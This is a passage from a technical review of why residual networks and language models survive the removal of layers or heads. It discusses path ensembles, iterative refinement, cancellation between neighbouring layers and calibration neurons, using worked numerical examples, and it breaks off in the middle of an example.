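To link this resilience to training, Veit and colleagues measured how much of the gradient reaches the start of the network along paths of different lengths. They sent the gradient backwards through randomly chosen sets of blocks, bypassing the rest, and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. They then multiplied the average gradient size for each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all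 paths.

Short paths are also the most likely to survive when a block is deleted. Removing one block from a 54-block network breaks half of the 27-block paths but only 19% of the 10-block paths. So if training works mainly through short paths, it adjusts each block to be useful when the signal bypasses most of the others, and the trained network should tolerate losing a few blocks.

Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch, so that it never used the longest paths. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%. This training method is a form of stochastic depth, so although the result shows that short paths are enough, it doesn't show that ordinary training makes little use of long ones.

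*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives further evidence that great depth is unnecessary on this benchmark. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42%, while two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%.

### Removing and swapping layers in language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran similar tests on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, and ran the models on a million tokens from The Pile. After these changes, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token.

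Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one, as the path picture predicts, because a deletion removes half of all paths while a swap alters only the quarter that go through both layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let gradient descent build ensembles of shallow subnetworks. They also found GPT-2 more robust than Pythia and suspect that dropout is one reason. But GPT-2 also has fewer parameters per layer, so each deletion removes less.

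Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed groups of consecutive layers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly level until they had removed about half the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B or 20% in Qwen models. It then dropped to chance. A little further training after the removal raised accuracy only modestly.

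Other measures worsened sooner. The error in predicting ordinary text rose with the number of layers removed, even after further training. Scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. The removed layers had therefore been doing something that MMLU barely measures.

Gromov and colleagues explain the robustness differently. Each layer's input includes the output of earlier layers, so deleting a layer gives every later layer an input it never received in training. The network's output is therefore not a sum of independent terms, a few of which could be removed without much change. They conclude that a model can lose a layer without much harm only if the layer barely changed the residual stream. They also predict that later layers are safer to remove, because fewer layers follow them, and their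 results largely confirm this.

### Why a late layer makes a small relative change

Most current language models are pre-normalised, meaning they rescale the stream to a standard size before passing it to each attention or MLP layer. The stream itself keeps growing because every layer adds to it.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses a short calculation to show why a late layer has to write a much longer vector than an early one to have the same influence. If $L$ layers write vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. After four writes, the length is about 2, and a fifth write turns the residual stream by about 27 degrees. After 64 writes, the length is about 8, and the next write turns the stream by only about 7 degrees.

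Late layers can learn, to some extent, to write larger outputs as the residual stream grows. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found that the learned weights in the normalisation layers, which scale what each layer reads, tend to grow with depth across 16 language models. But Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that in Llama 3.1 70B the size of each layer's write relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the model and recovers only in the last few layers. They point out that weight decay discourages the larger weights that late layers would need.

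*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pre-normalisation makes layers dispensable. The paper compared two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised the stream. Removing almost any layer after the first from the pre-normalised model reduced its accuracy only slightly. In the other model, which normalised the stream after each addition, the early layers were dispensable but the later ones were critical.

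This is good evidence that architecture affects which layers a model can do without, but the test was coarse. It used ARC-easy, a set of school science questions on which Srivastava and Kanan's models of about the same size scored 35–38%, while guessing gives about 25%.

It is less certain that the growth of the stream makes late layers weak. Sun and colleagues reduced the growth by scaling down the inputs to later layers. This improved the models' predictions, and they report that it also made later layers contribute more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the same method and found the opposite, with predictions settling at earlier layers than in an unmodified model. Srivastava and Kanan got better predictions with a method that makes the stream grow even more.

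A more direct test would use the design in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), which controls how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream so that all layers contribute about equally. If deleting a late layer does little harm mainly because its update to the stream is relatively small, deleting one should do more harm in a model with this design.

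### How far layers act as an ensemble

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues revived the ensemble view for language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). They measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia-410M rotates the residual stream. The first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers all rotated it by similar, much smaller angles. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotated it less. If the extra layers added new stages of processing, one would expect the other layers to rotate it by the same angles as in shallower models.

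They also separated the effect of depth on loss from the effects of width and training data, using about 200 results from Chinchilla models. The part of the loss due to depth was roughly proportional to $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers. Averaging would produce this pattern if every layer approximated the same transformation with its own independent error, because the average error would shrink as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ and the loss depends on its square. Losing one of 32 such layers would raise this part of the loss by only about 3%.

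Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. They also think layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging only within each group.

Residual networks are not strict ensembles, as Veit and colleagues themselves say. Members of a true ensemble have their own weights, and one can fail without affecting the rest. In a 54-block residual network, $2^{54}$ paths share 54 sets of weights that were trained together, and every block is part of half the paths. Real blocks are also nonlinear, so their outputs do not split into separate terms as in the three-block example, and deleting a block can change the computation along the remaining paths.

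Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every language model they tested. Deleting any layer removes exactly half of the paths, so the number of paths lost can't explain why the first layer matters more than others. They suggest that this layer acts as an extension of the token encoding. If so, the paths that skip it carry nothing the later layers can use.

Neighbouring layers respond to one another in most of the model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, which independent members of a collection would not do. This response, a form of cancellation, develops only during training, so the architecture alone cannot account for it.

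### Surviving a deletion without repairing it

As with pruned heads, a network can survive the loss of a layer for several reasons. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and its closest rival stays at 8:

| Why the answer survives | Direct effect lost | Change in later layers | New logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little was lost | 0.1 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Other paths do the same work | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
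| Later layers change | 1 | +0.7 | 9.7 | 0.7 |

The correct token stays first in all three cases, so measuring accuracy does not distinguish them. Only the last case counts as self-repair, whether it comes from active compensation or from the removal of erasure. Lad and colleagues cite self-repair as evidence for parallel paths, but parallel paths that continue unchanged produce only the result in the second row.

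Late layers add little relative to the size of the residual stream, but this does not explain self-repair either. It reduces both a layer's direct effect and the harm done by removing it, so it creates no gap between the two. It should even make active compensation less likely, because removing the layer barely changes the input to later layers.

Measurements in Llama 3.1 70B partly support the view of residual networks as collections of short paths. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the model, the outputs of later layers changed little, but the final predictions changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. The layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute separately to the prediction, without other layers compensating when one is skipped.

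However, they measured the change in a layer's whole output vector, which could hide some repair. If a later layer writes a vector of length 10 and the vector's component in the direction of "baseball" doubles from 0.5 to 1, the vector changes by only 5% of its length, but the layer's direct effect on "baseball" doubles. McGrath and colleagues identified the Hydra effect from direct effects like this one, and the path picture gives no reason to expect the Hydra effect.

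In the three-block example, the first block's direct effect is the single path $F_1y_0$, but deleting the block also removes the three longer paths that pass through it and then through later blocks. Self-repair is therefore the negative of the sum of those three paths.

If every block multiplies its input by 0.1, the three longer paths through the first block add up to 0.021. Deleting that block lowers the output by 0.121, more than its direct effect of 0.1, so self-repair is −0.021. If the two later blocks multiply by −0.1 instead, the longer paths add up to −0.019, so the output falls by only 0.081 and self-repair is +0.019.

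A residual network can therefore repair damage or make it worse, depending on whether later layers oppose or amplify what earlier layers wrote. Both kinds of network have the same eight paths, so the opposition must come from what the layers learn. For instance, each layer might learn to reduce the error that earlier layers left.

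## Later layers as correctors of earlier ones

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer of a network reads the current guess at the answer and reduces the remaining error. If this is right, self-repair is unsurprising, because removing a layer leaves a larger error in the residual stream, and later layers would write larger corrections without needing a mechanism specifically for handling damage.

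### Successive estimates of the same features

The idea comes from work on image networks. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) wanted to explain why a trained residual network still works after almost any single layer is removed. If every layer built a new representation out of the previous one, deleting a layer would leave the next one with an input it couldn't use. Counting short paths doesn't explain why the network still works, because a layer on a remaining path still receives an input that lacks some of the usual contributions.

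They propose that neighbouring blocks all estimate the same features. The first block produces a rough estimate and later blocks refine it, so deleting one makes the next block's input less accurate but doesn't change what it represents. If $a_i^k$ is feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value it is approaching, the proposal amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

The estimate may be far off for any one image, but the errors average out to zero at every block.

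A test of this idea used 5,000 images and a 50-layer ImageNet network whose blocks fall into four groups. In the first three groups, the blocks' estimates of the final values had an average error close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last group, the blocks underestimated the final values.

The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows the true target, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as the group's final output. But even a sum of random steps gets closer to its own endpoint as fewer steps remain. Greff and colleagues also accept that blocks could come to depend on a particular order of refinements, in which case deleting a block would do more harm.

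### When a block's output lowers the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason why training would produce this kind of refinement. Let $h_j$ be the running total before block $j$ and $F_j(h_j)$ what the block adds to it. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss the network would have if it made its prediction from $h$. If each addition is small, the final loss is approximately

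$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A block therefore lowers the loss when its output points against the gradient, which makes its term in the sum negative. Training lowers the final loss, so it tends to make these terms negative.

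For example, suppose the target is 1, the running total is 0.5 and the loss is half the squared error. The loss is then 0.125 and its gradient is −0.5. If the next block adds 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.05. The loss actually falls by 0.045. The formula overestimates the fall because it leaves out curvature.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each block's output and the gradient in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The similarity was negative for every block and more negative for later ones. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, and deleting the first block ruined the predictions. Later blocks made small changes, and most could be deleted one at a time without much harm. The researchers conclude that early blocks mainly build a representation and later blocks refine it.

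The later blocks of the deepest network mostly affected borderline images, whose classification would flip if a probability changed by less than 10%. When the researchers applied the last block 20 more times, scaling down its output to keep the values from exploding, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images, but the loss on the whole test set got worse.

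Layers in language models also tend to change the hidden state in a direction that reduces the loss. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the cosine between a layer's update and the loss gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer.

However, the formula describes an intact network, and a layer can satisfy it without being able to repair anything. Self-repair requires a layer's output to depend on how much error is left. If the right token always needs another 0.25 at some layer, a layer that always adds 0.25 will lower the loss every time, but it will add the same 0.25 after an ablation and so won't compensate for the missing component.

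### Four layers that each halve the error

Suppose the target is 1 and each of four layers removes half of the remaining error. The first layer writes 0.5, and the others write 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, for a total of 0.9375. If a researcher ablates the first layer, the second starts from an error of 1 instead of 0.5 and writes 0.5, and the last two also write twice as much as before:

| Ablated layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total | Direct effect lost | Share restored |
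|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | | |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0% |

Removing any one layer lowers the total by only 0.0625, because the three remaining layers each halve the error. The share of the removed layer's contribution that is restored depends on how many layers come after it. This repair doesn't require a spare layer or a layer that detects the ablation.

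The example matches some of the measurements. Its repair is partial and disappears at the end of the network, where McGrath and colleagues also found that the relationship between loss and compensation breaks down. The example can also match their figure of 70% for the middle layers. If each later layer removes a fraction $k$ of the remaining error, the $n$ layers after the ablated one together remove $1-(1-k)^n$ of the original error. With 14 later layers, $k$ only needs to be about 8% to reach 70%.

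But at that rate no single layer would restore more than 8% of the loss, since all 14 would contribute. A general tendency of every layer to reduce error can't explain why only one later attention layer responded strongly in the examples from McGrath and colleagues.

The example also can't produce repair that exceeds the loss, which Rushing and Nanda observed on some tokens. And it predicts the most repair for the earliest layers, but in real models those layers have hardly any direct effect to repair. The second mismatch is less serious if early layers mainly build a representation, as they do in the image networks.

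### Everyday errors as the training signal

The halving example assumes that every layer can read the remaining error from its input. But the residual stream doesn't contain the right answer, so a layer can only form its own estimate and compare it with the one already there.

Greff and colleagues derive the best way to combine two such estimates. Suppose an earlier estimate $a$ and a new estimate $H$ are both right on average and have independent errors with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$. The weighted average with the smallest error is

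$$a + w\,(H - a), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_H^2}$$

The later layer should therefore write $w(H-a)$. If the two estimates are equally reliable, $w$ is 0.5, and the combined estimate has half the error variance of either one. In the intact model, the two estimates agree on average, so the layer's output averages zero.

Suppose the true value is 1 and a researcher zeroes the component that wrote $a$. The later layer's own estimate is still about 1, so it writes about 0.5 and restores half of what was removed. If its estimate had three times the error variance of the earlier estimate, $w$ would be 0.25 and the layer would restore a quarter.

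The best argument for iterative inference as the origin of self-repair is probably that training never has to expose the model to a missing component. Correcting the ordinary errors of earlier layers already lowers the intact model's loss. In the model of parallel learning, a later component learned to amplify an earlier one because the earlier one's output was never too high, but ordinary errors include outputs that are too high. Learning to correct such errors also explains why repair would be partial, since a layer that replaced the earlier estimate completely would discard useful evidence.

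However, Greff and colleagues derived the rule for highway networks, in which a separate gate sets the weight $w$. A transformer layer has no such gate and would have to learn the subtraction itself.

### Predictions that improve layer by layer

Researchers can look for refinement in a language model by reading a provisional prediction from the residual stream after each layer. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and final matrix to the residual stream at that layer. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the residual stream as a path along which each point corresponds to a prediction of the next token.

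The logit lens gives poor results on several models, partly because a model's representations drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues corrected for this drift with a tuned lens, which adds a learned transformation for each layer. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens's predictions tended to converge smoothly on the model's final prediction, and perplexity fell with each successive layer. A transformation trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, which fits the idea that neighbouring layers refine the same features.

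Repeating a refinement step should also help, and modest evidence suggests that it does. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) re-applied a range of layers to the same residual stream without changing the model's parameters, and accuracy rose slightly but consistently on several benchmarks.

A prediction can improve at every layer without later layers correcting earlier ones. This would happen if each layer added its own evidence independently of the others, but then removing one layer would not change what the others added.

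Csordás and colleagues found something close to this in Llama 3.1 70B when they compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the model produced outputs that partly opposed the stream, erasing some of its content. Around the middle, layers began to strengthen what was already there. The model's provisional predictions started to approach its final one at about the same point.

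The layers that most clearly refine the prediction are therefore in the second half, yet their outputs changed little when the researchers skipped an earlier layer. This weakens the case for iterative inference as an explanation of self-repair, although a small change in a layer's whole output can greatly change its effect on one token.

The reasoning also risks being circular. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that work on tables of data, cites self-repair as evidence for iterative inference. If self-repair is the reason to believe in iterative inference, then the latter gives little independent support to any account of self-repair. The hypothesis needs evidence from experiments that do more than remove components and watch the model recover.

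### Heads that respond to work already done

Rushing and Nanda describe iterative inference in terms of tasks. Suppose an early component writes a signal that the next token should be a name copied from the text. The first head that can do this copies the name and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal stays in the residual stream, and a later head that can do the same task can copy the name instead.

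This version fits the Hydra effect better than the halving example does. Only heads that can perform the task would respond, and once one had done so, the others would have little left to do. A single later attention layer could then provide most of the compensation.

This explanation also implies that backup heads are ordinary heads that happen to be in later layers. Rushing and Nanda found cases in more general text where the backup heads from the Mary and John task copied names with nothing ablated. In the Mary and John sentences, the main name-copying heads, which are generally in earlier layers, seem to copy the name before the backups can. This would answer the objection that backups waste parameters, since they would be useful on other texts.

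In another test, the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main heads read. The backup heads began copying names, so both groups seem to respond to the same signal. But this intervention amounts to zeroing every attention head and MLP layer between the two groups, so it is itself a large ablation.

A more informative experiment adds a signal instead of removing one. Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output on a text, then ran the model again with that output added to the residual stream that the head reads. They found "self-repressing" heads, whose direct effect fell. For one such head, in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, they added the output at one, three and five times its original size, and the direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added.

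A head never reads its own output in normal use, but it reads the outputs of earlier heads. A self-repressing head would presumably write less when an earlier head has already done the same job, and more when a researcher ablates that earlier head. The response is proportional, which looks more like subtracting what is already in the residual stream than reacting to a yes-or-no signal that the task is complete. Ahmad and colleagues found similarly graded responses in other models.

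The experiment's result may have a simpler explanation. Each layer normalises its input, so adding a large vector shrinks the rest of the head's input, and the head might respond less for that reason alone. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from normalisation.

Other heads were "self-reinforcing", meaning their direct effect rose when they received their own output, and some heads showed a mixture of self-repression and self-reinforcement. A self-reinforcing head would make damage worse, because it would write less if an earlier head that does the same job were removed. Self-repressing heads therefore show that some heads can correct for work already done, but not that heads generally do.

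Rushing and Nanda acknowledge evidence against the hypothesis. In their experience, induction heads and previous-token heads, which carry information about each token to the position after it, don't seem to be repaired. They suggest that a model may need these functions on every text and so have heads dedicated to them. They also suggest that other functions may be too complex or resource-intensive for several layers to repeat. Their example is the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name in the Mary and John task.

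This counter-evidence is also uncertain. If other components compensate for previous-token and S-inhibition heads, the usual measure of self-repair would miss most of it, because these heads mainly supply information to other heads. For induction heads, Gong and colleagues found in eight models that some heads became more important after others were removed. The observation that induction heads lack repair was anecdotal, so Gong and colleagues' result probably deserves more weight.

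### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Patrawala and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that layers correct one another in undamaged models. They recorded the combined attention and MLP output that each layer adds to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, and compared these vectors for every pair of layers. In the five model families that showed cancellation, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. Typical values ranged from −0.15 to −0.3, and the lowest was about −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

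If two neighbouring layers write vectors of the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later layer cancels 20% of what the earlier one wrote. The rest of the later layer's output points in other directions.

A cosine of −0.2 is large in magnitude for the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, which have 4,096 coordinates. Two random vectors of that size would typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. Real outputs vary along fewer directions, so the researchers also compared neighbouring layers' outputs on different tokens. These cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The same-token average of −0.2 is about six standard deviations below that mean.

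The opposition varies across tokens and layers. The cosines formed two clusters, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. At each token, the researchers counted the pairs of neighbouring layers with a cosine below −0.1. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, "sustainability" averaged 7.6 such pairs and a line break averaged 12.4. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts. In long WikiText documents, the count rose by about one for every thousand tokens of earlier context.

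Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction is more common where a token's meaning depends on its context. The trend with position supports this better than the word lists do. Some date words, such as "Jul" and "Today", appeared exactly 100 times with no variation in their counts, so they probably came from an identical header at the start of each of the 100 conversations.

### How the opposition develops

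Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition was absent early in OLMo 7B's training. It first appeared between middle layers and grew stronger as it spread to more layers. The same happened in two OLMo 2 models. Training strengthened the pattern even though weight decay was shrinking any weights that didn't help, so the pattern probably either lowers the loss or is a side effect of something that does.

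If this cancellation were the main source of self-repair, the two should develop together. Researchers could test this by ablating heads in the same OLMo checkpoints. Self-repair can occur without the cancellation, as it does in GPT-2. Pythia may be another example, because it shows self-repair after training on fewer tokens than the cancellation took to develop in OLMo 7B. But Patrawala and colleagues did not test Pythia, and the cancellation may have developed sooner there.

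The cancellation doesn't occur quite where self-repair does, either. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda found repair mainly among heads in later layers. It also acts only between adjacent layers, but when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention layer at layer 18, the attention layer that responded was at layer 20.

MLP layers do most of the cancelling. Each MLP layer's output opposes the outputs of the attention layer before it and the previous MLP layer, while the outputs of different attention layers tend to point in similar directions. Cancellation is therefore a more plausible source of the MLP part of self-repair than of the Hydra effect, which involves attention layers.

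### Scaling and removing the previous layer's output

Two layers could write opposing vectors without either responding to the other, for example because both respond to the same earlier signal. To test for a direct response, Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of one layer's output reached the next layer, from none to twice the normal amount. They then measured the cosine between the first layer's original output and the next layer's new output.

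The more of the first layer's output the next layer received, the more strongly it opposed that output, in a nearly linear relationship. The correction began to level off only when the researchers amplified the output well beyond twice its normal size. When they removed the output completely, the cosine became positive, most clearly in earlier layers, which means the next layer was writing partly in the direction of the missing output.

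A single linear rule can produce both of these responses. Suppose a layer writes 1 in some direction and the next layer writes $0.1 - 0.3x$, where $x$ is how much of that output it receives:

- In the intact model, $x$ is 1, the next layer writes −0.2, and the total is 0.8.
- With the first layer ablated, $x$ is 0, the next layer writes 0.1, and the total is 0.1.

The total falls by only 0.7, while the direct effect was 1, so self-repair is 0.3. Removed erasure accounts for 0.2 of this and active compensation for 0.1. In this example, the two kinds of self-repair are parts of one continuous response.

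To test whether the next layer weakens everything the previous layer wrote or only some of it, the researchers calculated how that layer's output would change if its input shifted slightly in each direction. They did this for 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other and 50 in which they did not, and looked at the 50 directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly.

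In the opposing cases, the responses formed two clusters. One was near −1, which means that the layer fully reverses whatever arrives in that direction. The other was near +0.5, which means that it adds half as much again. In the other cases, there was a single cluster near zero. The effect on self-repair would differ sharply between these directions:

| Response to 1 unit from the previous layer | Amount left in the stream | Loss if the previous layer is ablated | Self-repair |
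|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (reversed) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (left alone) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.5 (reinforced) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The same pair of layers could therefore repair a loss on one token and worsen it on another, depending on which directions carry each token's logit. This may be one reason repair varies so much between tokens, even for a single head. But the calculation is reliable only for small changes. Its error was about 5% when the researchers changed the previous layer's output by up to a tenth, whereas an ablation removes that output entirely. The 50 directions also account for only just over 15% of the variation in the output.

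### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, whose attention heads can gather more context, removes those that don't fit. Their example is the token "202" in the number "1,808,202". A layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might then remove all but "million". The reversed directions would hold the removed features, and the reinforced directions would hold the kept ones.

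This would explain why the cancellation is selective, why it increases with context, and why one layer would write something that the next layer erases before any other layer can use it. However, the researchers did not test the hypothesis directly.

Even if the propose-and-reject account is right, it leaves much of self-repair unexplained. Ablating the layer that proposes candidates also removes the need to reject the wrong ones, which is removed erasure. But studies of self-repair usually measure the logit of the correct token or of the model's first choice. If the next layer rejects only wrong candidates, it does not suppress the right one, so the ablation should lower the right token's logit by the proposing layer's full direct effect. Propose and reject could still produce repair when a text continues with a token that the model had good reason to reject, or when the rejection is imprecise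 and partly suppresses the right token along with the wrong ones.

Another possible cause of the cancellation is normalisation. Layers normally receive a rescaled version of the residual stream, which doesn't show how long the original vector is or how large a layer's output must be to have an effect. A layer might therefore write too much, and the next layer might then remove some of it. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the next layer reverses only certain directions. The cancellation also persists in Gemma 2, which normalises each sublayer's input and output, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the output.

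They are also cautious about the link to self-repair. Completely removing a layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the support that the next layer then gives may come from a self-repair mechanism unrelated to the opposition in the intact model. The near-linear response makes a common cause plausible but doesn't prove that one mechanism produces all the measured effects.

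Error correction also does not easily explain the behavior of the late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied. In the intact model, these layers lower the logit of the leading token, even on factual prompts where that token is usually the right answer. A layer that reduces the remaining error would lower that logit only if earlier layers had made the model too confident in the answer.

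## Pressure against overconfident predictions

On the factual prompts that McGrath and colleagues used, a late layer that lowers the right answer's logit only makes predictions worse. But training also includes cases where the most likely token turns out to be wrong, and lowering an excessive logit reduces the loss in those cases by more than it increases the loss elsewhere. If a late layer subtracts more from stronger predictions, ablating a component that strengthened a prediction also makes the layer subtract less, which shows up as self-repair.

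### What overconfidence costs

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Its gradient with respect to the logit $z_t$ of token $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - y_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the token, and $y_t$ is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not. Training moves the logit against the gradient. If the model gives a token a probability of 98%, training pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.02 when the token comes next and down with a strength of 0.98 when it doesn't.

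Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the favourite is right 90% of the time. Let the logit be the favourite's score minus the other token's. The average gradient is then the favourite's probability minus 0.9:

| Logit | Probability of favourite | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Expected loss | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.413 | −0.17 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.31 | 0.325 | 0 |
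| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.418 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 6.00 | 0.602 | 0.10 |

If a late component lowers the logit of the model's top prediction from 4 to 2.2, the loss rises by 0.09 when the prediction is right and falls by 1.71 when it is wrong. For a prediction that is right 90% of the time, the expected loss falls by about 0.09. Too little confidence also raises the loss, so training pushes the model towards calibration, where its probabilities match how often its predictions are right.

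### From calibration to self-repair

Training could also remove the excess by weakening the earlier components. One possible reason it uses a later component instead is that components overlap on some texts but not on others.

Suppose two heads can detect the same clue that the next word is "baseball". In half the texts only one head detects it, and in the other half both do. Because the clue is the same, "baseball" is right 90% of the time in either case, and the ideal logit is always 2.2. If each head adds 2.2, the logit is too high, at 4.4, when both respond, but if each adds 1.1, it is too low when only one does. The best compromise is about 1.44 per head, which gives an average loss of 0.350. If a later component subtracts 2.2 when both heads respond, each head can add the full 2.2, and the loss falls to 0.325.

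If we ablate A on a text where both heads respond, B still adds 2.2, the later component has no excess to subtract, and the logit stays at 2.2. A's direct effect was 2.2, so self-repair is complete. On a text where only A responds, ablating it removes the whole 2.2 and self-repair is zero. This could be one reason Rushing and Nanda found such different amounts of repair for the same head on different tokens.

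If a later component subtracts 45% of the logit it receives, it repairs 45% of any drop in that logit, because it subtracts less when the logit is smaller. A component that always subtracts 1.8 would also reduce a logit of 4 to 2.2, but it wouldn't repair a drop because the amount it subtracts doesn't change.

The subtraction therefore has to depend on the model's current confidence, or on a signal that changes with it, and the component doing it has to come after the ablated one. The excess also has to vary between contexts. If every logit were too large by the same factor, training could shrink the final matrix, and no component would need to respond to the model's confidence.

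### Neurons that suppress likely tokens

Some late neurons lower the scores, or logits, of plausible tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the model's final matrix to find its effect on the output. Past the middle of the network, prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years, became increasingly common. Near the end, the balance shifted abruptly towards suppression neurons, which lower the logits of such a set.

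All five models showed this pattern. So did five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which rules out GPT-2's tied embeddings as the cause.

The suppression neurons were far more active when the next token was in the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to fire just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a set of tokens is plausible but not certain. Combining the outputs of several neurons with partly independent errors would then give a better calibrated estimate. They connect this to the MLP suppression that McGrath and colleagues observed, but they did not ablate upstream components to see whether the suppression eased.

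Rushing and Nanda came closer to testing the connection by ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looking for the neuron in that layer that compensated most on each token. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation, as the calibration account predicts. In Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the tokens where one head mattered most, the top compensating neuron out of the layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect.

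The compensating neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda think these may be suppression neurons. That would explain the variation, since each suppression neuron acts on a different set of tokens. If a few neurons controlled confidence in general, they should have recurred more often.

### Neurons that act through the normalisation scale

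Entropy neurons control confidence more generally. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies these neurons, which are in the last MLP layer and have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit.

In GPT-2 Small, the final matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and the logits move closer together. The ranking of tokens hardly changes, but the model becomes less confident.

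Stolfo and colleagues checked this by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, first letting the normalisation scale change and then holding it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For entropy neurons, the scale accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

A small example shows how such a neuron could repair a loss. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 3, and the neuron adds 4 in a perpendicular direction that the final matrix ignores. The total length is 5. If the correct token's score is 15 before normalisation, its logit is 15/5 = 3. Now ablate a head that supplied 3 of the 15, so its direct effect was 0.6:

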